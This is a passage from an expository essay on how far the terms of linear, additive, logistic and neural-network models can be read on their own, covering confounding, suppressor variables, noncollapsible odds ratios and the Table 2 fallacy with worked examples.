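Leaving out interactions made almost no difference to accuracy for intensive care and fraud, but it made the error 14% larger for house prices. Geography is a likely reason. The curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, where homes are expensive. But Redding, a much cheaper city about 300 kilometres north of San Francisco, has almost the same longitude as San Francisco, and an additive model has to give longitude the same contribution in both cities. The curve for latitude can make up some of the difference, but it also has to work for every other place at the same latitude. Someone reading the longitude curve would see exactly how the model uses longitude but could still get a poor idea of where homes are expensive.

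### Probabilities and log-odds

A logistic regression adds up its terms to get the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts this total into a probability p. On the log-odds scale, each term can be read alone. If a drug has a coefficient of −0.69 in a model of the risk of death, it halves the predicted odds of death for every patient, because e^(−0.69) is about 0.5.

The effect on the probability depends on the rest of the formula. For a patient with a 50% risk, halving the odds lowers the risk to 33%, which is 17 fewer deaths per 100 such patients. For a patient with a 1% risk, it lowers the risk to about 0.5%, or one fewer death per 200. The slope for covariate j on the probability scale is

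bⱼ × p × (1 − p)

and p depends on every covariate. A doctor who wants to know how much the model expects the drug to help a particular patient therefore has to work out the whole total first.

The mixed-derivative test confirms this. All the mixed derivatives are zero on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the mixed derivative for covariates j and k is bⱼbₖp(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero only where p is one half if both coefficients are nonzero.

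Researchers can therefore disagree about whether two causes of a disease interact while using the same model. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) discusses a definition from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who considers two exposures independent if their joint effect on risk equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the risk is 10% without either exposure and each exposure triples the odds. The risk is then 25% with one exposure and 50% with both. The separate effects add up to 30 percentage points, but the joint effect is 40. Rothman would call this an interaction, although the logistic model has no interaction term.

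*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if it disappears when the outcome is measured on a different scale. The interaction between area and bathrooms in the price formula is removable. In the factored version, 0.5 × (area + 60) × (bathrooms + 4) − 20, adding 20 and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln(price + 20) = ln 0.5 + ln(area + 60) + ln(bathrooms + 4)

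A reader can now study area and bathrooms separately, but has to think about the logarithm of the price plus 20, a quantity buyers don't care about. Taking logarithms also makes Newton's law of gravity additive, and the change of scale is more natural there because a fixed difference in logarithms corresponds to a fixed ratio between forces.

No such change of scale can help if an extra bathroom raises the price of a large house but lowers the price of a small flat, because any scale that keeps prices in the same order would still show a rise in one case and a fall in the other.

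The sign of a coefficient gives the direction of its effect on both the total and the probability, because a higher total always means a higher probability. Only the size of the effect on the probability depends on the other terms.

### Objections about large models

Lipton denies that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks, arguing that they lose simulatability when they have very many covariates, and decomposability when the covariates are calculated from the original data in complicated ways. Only the second problem can make single terms harder to read.

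Many researchers nevertheless ask for few terms. Tull and colleagues call linear models a standard example of an interpretable model, but note that in practice people usually consider one truly interpretable only when few of its weights are nonzero. Seber and Braatz (2024), in *LCEN*, write that even a linear model with hundreds or thousands of coefficients can become "unwieldy and uninterpretable". They present a method that produces models with fewer terms, and test how well it predicts and whether it picks the right terms. Those tests don't measure the size at which people stop understanding a model.

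Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*. They argue that a linear model with many understandable covariates is still interpretable, though they accept that nobody can simulate it mentally. They compare it to the Linux source code, which may overwhelm a developer but can still be interpreted. This conclusion depends partly on their definition of interpretability, which only requires that explanations be possible in terms a person understands.

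The comparison with Linux understates how easy a linear model is to read in parts. A programmer who changes one line often has to check what other lines do with the result, but nobody has to check the other terms in a linear model to find the effect of one. So Zhang and colleagues are right that a large linear model remains readable term by term, and "unwieldy" is a fairer word for it than "uninterpretable". A seller with 200 coefficients can easily find out what the model adds for a new roof, but would struggle to say which kinds of house it overvalues, because that means considering many terms together, including small ones that may add up to a large amount. Someone looking for a single absurd coefficient may also get tired or distracted before reaching it.

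Engineered covariates are a more serious problem. Consider

predicted price = 100 + 3 × area − 0.005 × area² + 30 × bathrooms

This model is linear if we treat area² as a separate covariate. But nobody can change area² without changing area, so the coefficient −0.005 doesn't describe the effect of any possible change to a house. Combining the two area terms into one curve solves this and makes the formula an additive model of area and bathrooms.

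That solution doesn't work when an engineered covariate combines different inputs. If someone stores area × bathrooms in a column called V, the price formula with an interaction becomes a linear model of three columns: 100 + 2 × area + 30 × bathrooms + 0.5 × V. Raising V by one still adds 0.5 if area and bathrooms stay fixed, but this can't happen to a real house because V is their product. The terms of a linear model are therefore guaranteed to be readable only if the covariates are understandable and can vary separately.

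Lipton notes that people often engineer the inputs of linear models to make them as accurate as neural networks, which tend to use raw or lightly processed data. In his own research on patients' records, linear models came close to the networks' performance only when they were no longer decomposable. The simpler formula may then have inputs that are harder to understand.

### What kind of understanding this is

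Räz asks what it means to understand the function a model computes. Philosophers have suggested that people grasp something when they can work out what would happen if part of it changed, or can anticipate its behaviour without detailed calculation. People can do both with a linear model. Räz adds that they also grasp it through its algebraic form. A reader who sees a sum of separate terms can tell that the covariates don't interact, without knowing any of the coefficients.

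Additive models require the further step of looking at graphs. The form shows which curves a reader may study separately, but the reader needs the graphs to see what each curve does. Räz thinks that people often understand models by looking at the form and at pictures of its parts, and that earlier philosophers paid too little attention to the form.

People can also understand models that aren't additive, such as decision trees. Suppose a tree predicts a price of 200 for any home under 60 square metres. For larger homes, it predicts 280 with one bathroom and 340 with more. A second bathroom adds nothing in a small home and 60 in a large one, so area and bathrooms interact. The tree is still easy to follow because the reader can see how its questions divide homes into groups. But the reader can't infer the price of large homes from the price of small ones, whereas in a linear model a bathroom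 adds the same amount in every home.

Räz concludes that interpretability is a matter of degree. It generally falls as a model gains inputs, grows in size, uses more complicated curves or includes more complicated interactions. He doesn't think these factors can always be combined into a single score. For example, an additive model with jagged curves is easier to read than a model with straight lines and a few interactions because it has no interactions, but harder to read because its curves are more complicated. He also replies to Lipton that having many inputs makes every kind of model harder to understand, so this isn't a special weakness of linear models.

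Räz deliberately leaves out whether a model is right about the world. Lipton objects that adding or removing other covariates can change the weights of a linear model, and Räz accepts this but treats it as a different problem. A person can fully understand that the price model adds 30 for each bathroom without knowing whether building one would raise a house's sale price by 30.

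## What "other things being equal" assumes about a coefficient

An estate agent could read the bathroom coefficient of 30 in the house-price model in three ways, and might say "other things being equal" with each. As a fact about the formula, it means that entering one more bathroom, with the same floor area, raises the predicted price by 30. As a comparison, it means that homes with one more bathroom sell for 30 more on average than other homes of the same size. As the effect of an intervention, it means that adding a bathroom without changing the floor area will raise a home's price by 30 on average.

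Only the fact about the formula follows from the algebra. The comparison also depends on whether the formula matches the average prices of real homes. If a bathroom is worth 50 in small flats and 70 in large ones, a model without an interaction might have a coefficient of 60, which is wrong for both.

Even a correct reading of a coefficient compares only cases that match on the model's other variables. The lecture notes *Interpreting Regressors* give an invented example in which a model predicts hurdlers' skill from their height and weight. A positive coefficient for height means that taller hurdlers are better on average than shorter hurdlers of the same weight. At the same weight, taller people are thinner, so the comparison is really between thinner and stockier hurdlers. Tall hurdlers might still be worse than short ones overall, because they also tend to weigh more.

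To read the coefficient as the effect of adding a bathroom, a person has to know why some homes have more bathrooms than others. If owners who add bathrooms also repair their roofs, and the model has no covariate for repairs, part of the 30 is the value of a sound roof. The pneumonia model had the same problem, because it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma when they had in fact received more aggressive care, which lowered their risk.

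### Keeping other factors equal, or keeping them out

Economists popularized the phrase in Latin, as ceteris paribus. Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that an economist studies one cause at a time and shuts the disturbing causes away in "a pound called Caeteris Paribus". Philosophers later noticed that the phrase covers two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) explains the distinction, which comes from Gerhard Schurz.

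A comparative law describes what happens when one factor changes and other factors stay the same, whatever their values. For example, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely. An exclusive law holds only when disturbing factors are absent. For example, planets move in ellipses if no force except the sun's pull has a noticeable effect on them. A strong pull from another star would spoil the ellipse even if the pull never changed.

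A coefficient in a linear model resembles a comparative law, because the formula adds 30 for a bathroom at any floor area. Schurz proved that a cause obeys a comparative law in all circumstances exactly when it doesn't interact with the other causes. This lack of interaction is the causal counterpart of additivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparative laws that hold in all circumstances are rare. Most comparative laws also need an exclusive condition. For instance, gas expands in proportion to its temperature only if it is close to an ideal gas.

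The price of a bathroom probably needs such a condition too. The linear formula in the apartment experiments added $350,000 for each bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. A linear formula doesn't show where its coefficients stop being sensible, so the reader has to supply specific limits. If someone claims that a bathroom adds 30 in "normal" homes and then calls every exception abnormal, no sale could disprove the claim.

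Comparative laws hold fixed only the factors that the changing factor doesn't influence. Alcohol slows a driver's reactions, so a law relating alcohol to accidents allows reaction time to change. A linear model instead holds fixed only the covariates it includes. If it includes reaction time, the coefficient for alcohol leaves out the accidents that alcohol causes by slowing reactions. If it omits the time of day, and people drink more before driving at night, the coefficient includes some of the danger of driving in the dark. A model can therefore include too many covariates or too few for the question someone wants to answer.

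A randomised experiment doesn't require a complete list of the other factors. Researchers split people into two groups at random and change one factor in one group. Apart from chance differences, the groups then match on everything the change doesn't influence, including factors nobody has thought of. The change can still have side effects that mislead the researchers. The encyclopedia gives the example of a new teaching method that gets better results only because its novelty motivates the teachers.

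### Leaving out a covariate

Suppose that an outcome follows

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂

and that x₂ is on average half of x₁. If someone leaves x₂ out of the model, x₁ has to stand in for it. On average, y is then 2x₁ + 3 × 0.5x₁, so the coefficient of x₁ becomes 3.5. This happens in least squares, the usual way of fitting a linear model, which picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. In general, leaving out x₂ changes the coefficient of x₁ from b₁ to

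b₁ + b₂ × d

where d is the average rise in x₂ when x₁ rises by one.

The house-price model can produce the same numbers. Suppose that homes of 40 square metres have one bathroom on average, and that the average rises by one for every further 20 square metres. If bathrooms are left out of the model, the formula 100 + 2 × area + 30 × bathrooms becomes 70 + 3.5 × area. Both coefficients for area are correct. The 2 is the price difference per square metre between homes with the same number of bathrooms, and the 3.5 is the average difference per square metre when the number of bathrooms is allowed to vary with area.

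Leaving out a covariate can even reverse a sign. *Interpreting Regressors* includes an exercise on faculty salaries at a small college in the American Midwest in the 1970s. With sex as the only covariate, women earned $3,340 less than men on average. When the researchers added years of service, the formula became

predicted salary = 18,065 + 201 × woman + 759 × years

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. Together, the two results imply that men had worked there for 8.7 years on average and women for 4.1. At $759 a year, that difference accounts for slightly more than the whole gap.

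The figure of 201 compares women and men with the same length of service, so it doesn't settle whether the college treated women fairly. If the college had refused to hire women until recently, or had driven them out early, their shorter service would be a result of unfair treatment, and holding length of service fixed would hide that.

The same uncertainty applies to the 2 and the 3.5. If raising x₁ causes x₂ to rise, as when owners who extend a house usually add a bathroom, the full effect of x₁ is 3.5 and the 2 leaves part of it out. If x₂ instead comes first and affects both x₁ and the outcome, x₂ is called a confounder, the effect of x₁ is 2, and the 3.5 is misleading. Data on the three variables can look exactly the same in both situations, so choosing between 2 and 3.5 requires other knowledge about what causes what.

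### Covariates that can't stay fixed

Some comparisons are impossible, as with area and area² in the earlier price formula. *Interpreting Regressors* points out that a number x can rise by one without changing x² only when it goes from −½ to ½.

Separate measurements can be almost as closely related. The tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the widely used software library scikit-learn, fits a linear model to the 1985 wages of 534 American workers. Its coefficients include 0.055 for each year of education, 0.035 for each year of experience and −0.031 for each year of age.

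The tutorial reads these coefficients as dollars per hour, but the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so they correspond to percentage changes. The −0.031 means that each year of age lowers the predicted wage by about 7%, with education and experience fixed. But in this data, a person can hardly be a year older without having an extra year of either education or experience. In the five rows the tutorial prints, age always equals education plus experience plus six. The averages for all 534 people fit the same rule to within a hundredth of a year, which suggests that whoever compiled the data calculated experience from age and education.

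The coefficients make more sense when a reader combines them into changes that can happen:

| Change | Sum of coefficients | Change in predicted wage |
|---|---|---|
| One more year at work, so one year older | 0.035 − 0.031 | +1% |
| One more year of education at the same age, so one year less experience | 0.055 − 0.035 | +5% |
| One more year of education with the same experience, so one year older | 0.055 − 0.031 | +6% |

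Someone who read the coefficient for education alone would expect a rise of 13%, more than twice as much as in either realistic case.

If the rule about age held exactly for everyone, the data could not determine the separate coefficients. Adding 0.1 to the coefficients for education and experience, subtracting 0.1 from the one for age and adjusting the constant would leave every prediction the same. The rule holds almost exactly, so the separate values depend on small chance variations in the data. When scikit-learn fitted the model 25 times, each time to a different four-fifths of the sample, the coefficients for age and experience always had opposite signs. Without age in the model, the coefficient for experience varied much less.

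The tutorial also fitted a version with a penalty on large coefficients. This version predicted wages about as well, but its coefficients for age and experience were both positive. The sign of the age coefficient therefore depended on the fitting method.

### A coefficient for something unrelated to the outcome

It is natural to assume that a covariate with a large coefficient has something to do with the outcome. Parcels provide a counterexample. Suppose that a shop knows the total weight of each parcel and the weight of the empty box, and wants the weight of the contents. The best formula is

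contents = 1 × total weight − 1 × box weight

If the shop picks boxes at random, the weight of a box is unrelated to the weight of its contents, but the coefficient for box weight is still as large as the one for total weight. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the general case, in which one covariate is a signal plus noise, another is the noise alone, and the best predictor of the signal subtracts the second from the first. Statisticians call a covariate like the box weight a suppressor, because it improves the prediction only by removing unwanted variation from another covariate.

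The −1 is still a correct comparison. Among parcels with the same total weight, those with heavier boxes have lighter contents. It doesn't mean that heavy boxes usually hold light things. It also doesn't give the effect of changing the box. Moving the contents into a heavier box raises the total weight and the box weight by the same amount, so the prediction stays the same.

Suppressors also occur in medicine. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can predict the disease better from blood pressure if it also includes age. Age then gets a coefficient although it is unrelated to the disease, and this coefficient can even be larger in magnitude than the one for blood pressure. In one of the paper's examples, the noise in an informative covariate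 has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in an unrelated one and is twice as large. The best coefficients are then in the proportion 1 to −1.8.

The consequences are more serious when the covariate is a protected characteristic, such as sex in a model for hiring. A coefficient for sex doesn't by itself show that the model favours men. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the model may instead be removing the influence of sex from another covariate, such as a test on which men and women score differently for reasons unrelated to the job.

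They conclude that even simple models, including additive models with curves and models with few terms, can't be interpreted unambiguously without knowing how the data arose. This is right about what a coefficient implies for the world, but a coefficient can still be read as a fact about the formula. A shop assistant who knows nothing about how the shop chooses boxes can still see that the model subtracts the box weight.

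*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes an alternative that Haufe and others proposed in 2014. Instead of the coefficient, the reader looks at the covariance between each covariate and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. For the box weight, this covariance is zero. However, the covariance doesn't show whether the formula uses a covariate, because one that the formula ignores can have a large covariance with the output if it varies with one that the formula uses.

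### An odds ratio that changes without confounding

In all these examples, a coefficient changes or is misleading because the covariates are related. In a logistic regression, a coefficient can change even when the covariates are unrelated. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.5 in older patients and from 0.5 to 0.8 in younger ones. Half the patients are older, and a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of ages.

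| | Chance untreated | Chance treated | Difference | Ratio of chances | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Younger patients | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| All patients | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.86 | 3.45 |

The odds ratio is the odds of recovery with treatment divided by the odds without it, where the odds are p / (1 − p) and p is the probability of recovery. It is 4 for both older and younger patients, but 3.45 for everyone together. The treatment's coefficient in a logistic regression is therefore ln 4, or 1.39, if the model includes age, and ln 3.45, or 1.24, if it doesn't. Both coefficients are correct, and the difference between them is not due to confounding.

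Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The difference in chances meets this condition because it is 0.30 throughout. The ratio of chances does too, because 1.86 is a weighted average of 2.50 and 1.60. The odds ratio isn't collapsible, because it is 4 in both subgroups but 3.45 in the whole population. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* argues this from a similar example. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) lists the hazard ratio, which medical researchers use to compare how quickly events such as deaths occur, as another measure that isn't collapsible.

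The discrepancy can be much larger. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, imagine a randomised trial in which patients have a covariate spread evenly between −10 and 10. The treatment multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10. But most patients are almost certain to have the outcome or almost certain not to, with or without treatment, so multiplying their odds barely changes their chances. Across all patients, the chance of the outcome rises only from 50% to about 62%, an odds ratio of 1.6.

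Daniel and colleagues trace the problem to the curve that turns a total into a probability. The curve has to bend to keep probabilities between 0 and 1, so averaging the groups' probabilities before comparing the odds gives a different answer from comparing the odds within each group. *Rothman diagrams* (2025) explains that the overall odds ratio is closer to 1 (no effect) than the odds ratio the subgroups share. The gap is small unless the covariate strongly affects the outcome and the subgroups' odds ratio is far from 1.

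Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, complain that statisticians often treat confounding and noncollapsibility as the same issue. Some researchers decide whether a covariate is a confounder by adding it to the model and checking whether the coefficient they care about changes. In the trial above, this test would wrongly identify age as a confounder. Collapsibility can also depend on study design. A case-control study compares people who have a disease with selected people who don't, and according to *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, whether its odds ratio is collapsible depends on how those people are selected.

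Which odds ratio is more useful depends on the decision. A doctor who knows a patient's age would want the 4, while an official estimating the effect on a whole country might prefer the 3.45. Researchers can calculate the overall odds ratio from a model that includes age. They use the model to predict each patient's chance of the outcome with and without treatment, average each set of predictions, and work out the odds ratio from the two averages.

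### One table with several kinds of effect

Medical papers often describe the participants in Table 1 and list the coefficients of a model in Table 2, or odds ratios calculated from them. Readers tend to interpret every row of the second table in the same way. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why this is a mistake, using an imagined study of whether infection with HIV raises the risk of a stroke. Older people and smokers are more likely to have a stroke and, in this example, also more likely to become infected. In a causal diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to something it affects:

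- age → smoking, HIV, stroke
- smoking → HIV, stroke
- HIV → stroke

To find the effect of HIV, the researchers have to include smoking and age in the model, because both are confounders. If the diagram is right, the coefficient for HIV then represents its total effect on the log-odds of a stroke.

The coefficient for smoking includes only smoking's direct effect on the risk of a stroke. Smoking also raises that risk by making HIV infection more likely, but the model holds HIV fixed. The coefficient for age leaves out even more, because the model holds both smoking and HIV fixed. It describes people who get older without changing how much they smoke or becoming infected, which no doctor could or should arrange for everyone. In both cases, the list of variables held fixed is too long. In Schurz's comparative law about smoking, HIV would be free to change, because smoking influences it.

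The list may also be too short for some rows but not others. Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured factor to the diagram that affects only smoking and stroke. Long-term stress might be an example. The coefficient for HIV is still valid, because stress is connected with infection only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. But the coefficient for smoking is confounded, because smokers are under more stress.

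The coefficient for age also becomes misleading, even though stress has no effect on age. If age and stress both make people smoke more, then among people who smoke the same amount, the older ones tend to be under less stress, because their age already accounts for some of their smoking. Comparing old and young people who smoke the same amount therefore also compares less stressed people with more stressed ones, which makes age look less dangerous than it is.

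Westreich and Greenland recommend either reporting only the effect the model was built to estimate or fitting a separate model for each effect. In their first diagram, estimating the total effect of smoking requires a model with smoking and age, while estimating the total effect of age requires a model with age alone. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a guide from the makers of DAGitty, a program for drawing causal diagrams, warns that usually at most one coefficient in a model represents a total effect.

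### The fallacy in three million births

Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, measured how much difference this makes in real data. They used records of 2,963,888 births in California between 2007 and 2012, leaving out twins and other multiple births. They mainly wanted to know how much preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, raises the risk of a premature birth. Their model also included previous premature births, alcohol abuse and whether the mother had less than 12 years of education. They then estimated the total effects of these three covariates in separate models. Every model accounted for the mother's age, race, weight and smoking.

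| | Risk ratio in the shared model | Risk ratio in a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | 4.65 | – |
| Previous premature birth | 3.56 | 3.91 |
| Alcohol abuse | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Less than 12 years of education | 1.12 | 1.13 |

A risk ratio of 3.56 means that the risk is 3.56 times as high. For previous premature births, the separate model gives a ratio 10% higher, because Bandoli and colleagues assume that an earlier premature birth affects a later one partly through preeclampsia. In their data, about 6.6% of women with a previous premature birth had preeclampsia, compared with 3.4% of other women. Since preeclampsia multiplies the risk by 4.65, this difference should raise the ratio by roughly 10%, which matches the model. This calculation is the equivalent, for ratios, of the change from 2 to 3.5.

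The risk ratio for alcohol abuse changed more. Removing preeclampsia from the model raised it from 1.49 to 1.61. Adding drug abuse, which the researchers treated as a confounder of alcohol abuse, then lowered it to 1.15. They describe the overall change as a 23% reduction, but the reduction is larger for someone deciding whether to fund a programme against alcohol abuse, because the estimated extra risk falls from 49% to 15%.

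All of this depends on the causal diagram, which the researchers call simplistic. They acknowledge that preeclampsia in an earlier pregnancy may have caused the previous premature birth, in which case the 3.91 is confounded too. They also doubt their assumption that drug abuse is connected with preeclampsia only through alcohol. The study is therefore better evidence that the estimates depend on which covariates are included than that the separate models give the true effects.

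### When a coefficient stays the same

Education's coefficient hardly changed because the same share of women with and without preeclampsia, 23.9%, had less than 12 years of education. The coefficient also represents a total effect in the shared model, because education doesn't affect any of the other listed covariates in the researchers' diagram. The model therefore contains two total effects, so DAGitty's "at most one" is a rule of thumb.

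Adding x₂ to a least-squares model leaves the coefficient of x₁ unchanged only if the b₂ × d part of b₁ + b₂ × d is zero. This happens when x₂ gets a coefficient of zero, or when d is zero, meaning that x₂ doesn't tend to rise or fall with x₁. If the model already has other covariates, d refers to cases with the same values of those covariates. Adding a covariate that is uncorrelated in the data with all the existing ones changes none of their coefficients. Greenland, Robins and Pearl note that adding an independent covariate also leaves the coefficients unchanged in models of the logarithm of the average outcome, such as the one for births, but can change them in logistic regression.

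Researchers can create this condition for one covariate by randomising it. If a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, the treatment is nearly uncorrelated with age, income and any other trait people had before the trial. Adding those covariates to a least-squares model then barely changes the treatment's coefficient. The coefficients of age and income may still change a great deal as other covariates are added, since nobody randomised them. Adding a variable that the treatment affects, such as blood pressure a month later, can also change the treatment's coefficient.

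Covariates in observational data are usually correlated, so cutting a price model from 200 covariates to ten will probably make the remaining coefficients absorb part of what the other 190 contributed. The bathroom term is still coefficient × bathrooms, and a reader still needs only that coefficient to see what another bathroom adds to the prediction. But the coefficient may change from 30 to 45, and it now measures the difference one bathroom makes between homes that match on nine other covariates instead of 199.

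A term in a linear model therefore keeps its form when the model grows or shrinks, but its value and meaning depend on which covariates the model includes. To be complete as a comparison, "A bathroom adds 30" needs a qualifier such as "among homes of the same floor area." A buyer can check the qualified statement against recorded sales, but an owner thinking of building a bathroom also needs to know why the homes with more bathrooms have them.

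## What happens to a term that is fed into a neural network

Once a person has calculated a term in a linear model, they only have to add it to the others. Many models do more with a term. A bank might calculate a familiar ratio, such as debt divided by income, and feed it into a neural network along with 50 other inputs. The ratio keeps its definition, and a loan officer can still calculate it by hand, but can no longer say how a higher value changes the prediction.

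### Adding up the paths

Call the readable quantity t₁ and the other inputs t₂, t₃ and so on. In a network with one hidden layer, unit j first calculates a weighted sum:

zⱼ = wⱼ₁t₁ + wⱼ₂t₂ + … + bⱼ

Each unit then applies a function σ, such as max(0, z). The prediction is a constant plus the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by its outgoing weight vⱼ.

Suppose that t₁ rises by a small amount d. The sum zⱼ then changes by wⱼ₁ × d. The unit's value changes by that amount times the slope of σ at zⱼ, written σ′(zⱼ), and the prediction changes by vⱼ times the result. Adding up all the units and dividing by d gives the slope of the prediction in t₁:

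v₁ × σ′(z₁) × w₁₁ + v₂ × σ′(z₂) × w₂₁ + …

This is the chain rule of calculus. Each product contains the weights along one path from t₁ to the prediction and the slope of the unit on that path. In a deeper network, a path passes through one unit in every layer, so its product has more weights and slopes. *Deep Fundamental Factor Models* (Dixon and Polson, 2020) compares this with linear regression, where the same calculation gives a single coefficient.

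The weights are fixed after training, but the slopes still vary because zⱼ depends on every input the unit uses. The effect of t₁ can therefore depend on t₂, t₃ and the other inputs.

With max(0, z), a unit's slope is 1 when z is above zero and 0 when z is below, so every path is either on or off. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) write the output of such a network as a fixed list of weight products, one per path, combined with a table of zeros and ones that depends on the input. The list can be very long. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) put the number of paths in ResNet18, an image-recognition network, at about 10⁵³. Even a network with two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,500 paths from each input.

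The effect of t₁ doesn't always depend on the other inputs. If some units take only t₁ and their values go straight into the final sum, they contribute a curve in t₁ alone, as in the neural additive models of Agarwal and colleagues. The dependence can also cancel out between paths. For example, max(0, t₁ + t₂) − max(0, −t₁ − t₂) always equals t₁ + t₂, so the slope in t₁ is 1 everywhere even though both units switch on and off. The chain rule shows why nobody can rule out interactions by looking only at the weights on t₁, but it doesn't prove that a particular network has them.

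### One term with opposite effects

Two hidden units are enough to make a term's effect change direction. Let t₁ be 0.5 × bathrooms, let t₂ be 0.1 × (area − 50), and let the network be

f = max(0, t₁ + t₂) − 2 × max(0, t₁ − t₂)

A home with two bathrooms has t₁ = 1, whatever its size. The effect of a third bathroom is another matter:

| Floor area | t₂ | Units above zero | Slope in t₁ | Change in f from a third bathroom |
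|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m² | 5 | First | +1 | +0.5 |
| 45 m² | −0.5 | Both | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.5 |
| 30 m² | −2 | Second | −2 | −1 |

Increasing t₁ raises the output for the largest home but not for the other two. The term has the same value and definition for all three homes, and computing it takes one multiplication. The network is also short, with only six operations once t₁ and t₂ are known.

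Each unit is either on or off, so two units have four possible patterns. Only three can occur here, because turning both units off would need a negative number of bathrooms. A network with k units has up to 2ᵏ patterns. Within one pattern the network is a linear model whose coefficients a reader could use in the ordinary way, but another pattern can have different coefficients.

The number 2ᵏ is an upper limit that a layer may not reach. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces. Dixon and Polson show that three units can therefore produce at most seven of their eight patterns. With 100 units on two inputs, the maximum is 5,051. The limit matters less when there are more inputs. Dixon and Polson predicted the returns of American shares from 49 characteristics of each company, and with 49 inputs a layer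 of 50 units can produce all but one of its 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵. A dataset can't contain more patterns than rows, but with so many possible patterns, many rows could have one of their own.

### Slope, direction and role

The lack of a single slope is the mildest problem. Additive models with curves also have this problem, and a reader can deal with it by looking at a graph. But in the network above, the graph for bathrooms changes with floor area. At 60 square metres, a second bathroom raises f by 0.5 and a third lowers it by 0.5, while at 100 square metres both raise it. With 50 inputs, the reader would need a separate graph for t₁ for every combination of values of the other 49.

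Losing the direction of an input's effect is worse. With a logistic regression, a regulator can check that late payments never improve a credit score by looking at the sign of one coefficient. In a network, the direction can change when some paths from an input have positive weight products and others have negative ones, as with the +1 and −2 in the example. If all the products are positive or zero and σ never decreases, the slope can't be negative. A designer can impose this condition, but it rules out some functions that might fit the data better.

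Dixon and Polson summarise each input by the distribution of its slopes over the data. They use a smooth σ because max(0, z) has no slope at its kink. The distribution is more informative than an average. If the slope for bathrooms were +1 in half of the homes and −1 in the other half, the average would be zero, even though a bathroom mattered in every home.

A readable quantity can also be a unit inside the network, and then its role is uncertain too. One example is the earlier hidden unit, max(0, 0.5 × area − 12 × bathrooms − 4). Every prediction stays the same if we double everything inside the brackets and halve the unit's outgoing weight. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that predictions also stay the same if the unit swaps places with another in its layer and their weights move with them. These changes are fairly harmless, like switching from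 metres to feet or renumbering the rows of a table, and they don't affect the weight products along the paths.

Other changes alter what a unit seems to be about. Let a be the amount by which a home's area exceeds the average, and b the amount by which its number of bathrooms does, both on a common scale. These two networks always give the same output:

max(0, a) + max(0, b) + max(0, −a − b)

max(0, −a) + max(0, −b) + max(0, a + b)

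For instance, with a = 2 and b = −3, both give 3. Someone studying the first network would find a unit that responds only to larger-than-average homes, while in the second they would find one that responds only to smaller-than-average homes. Each description is right about its unit, but the predictions give no reason to prefer either. The weights are not identifiable, meaning that different values can give the same predictions.

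### Coefficients that change with the input

One response is to keep the look of a linear model and let its coefficients vary. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, propose a self-explaining network of the form

f(x) = θ₁(x) × h₁(x) + θ₂(x) × h₂(x) + …

where each h is an input or a concept calculated from the inputs, and a neural network works out the coefficients θ separately for every case. A user gets a short list of coefficients with each prediction.

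Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that, without further constraints, this is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. The two-unit example shows why. For the home of 100 square metres, t₁ is 1, t₂ is 5 and f is 6. Coefficients of 1 and 1 give the right total, but so do 6 and 0. Only the first pair gives the true effect of changing t₁ or t₂, and someone who saw the second pair would think floor area was irrelevant.

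To prevent this, they add a penalty during training for any difference between the coefficients and the network's actual slopes. By the product rule, the slope in t₁ is θ₁ plus a contribution from θ₁ and θ₂ changing as t₁ changes. The penalty makes that contribution small, so that near any given case the model behaves like a linear one with the displayed coefficients.

This solves a real problem, but it doesn't restore a fixed direction. The two-unit network already meets the condition perfectly except at its kinks. Its coefficients are 1 and 1 for the home of 100 square metres, and −1 and 3 for the home of 45, where −1 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) gives the correct output of −2.5. The coefficients equal the true slopes in both cases, yet the one for bathrooms still changes sign. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that their model is simple locally but not globally, because global simplicity would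 reduce what it can learn.

A local coefficient is useful to someone who wants to know about one decision. A seller with a two-bathroom home of 45 square metres can learn from it that another bathroom would lower the output. But the coefficients don't show the range of sizes over which this holds. For two-bathroom homes, the range is 40 to 60 square metres, which the seller could discover only by trying other sizes.

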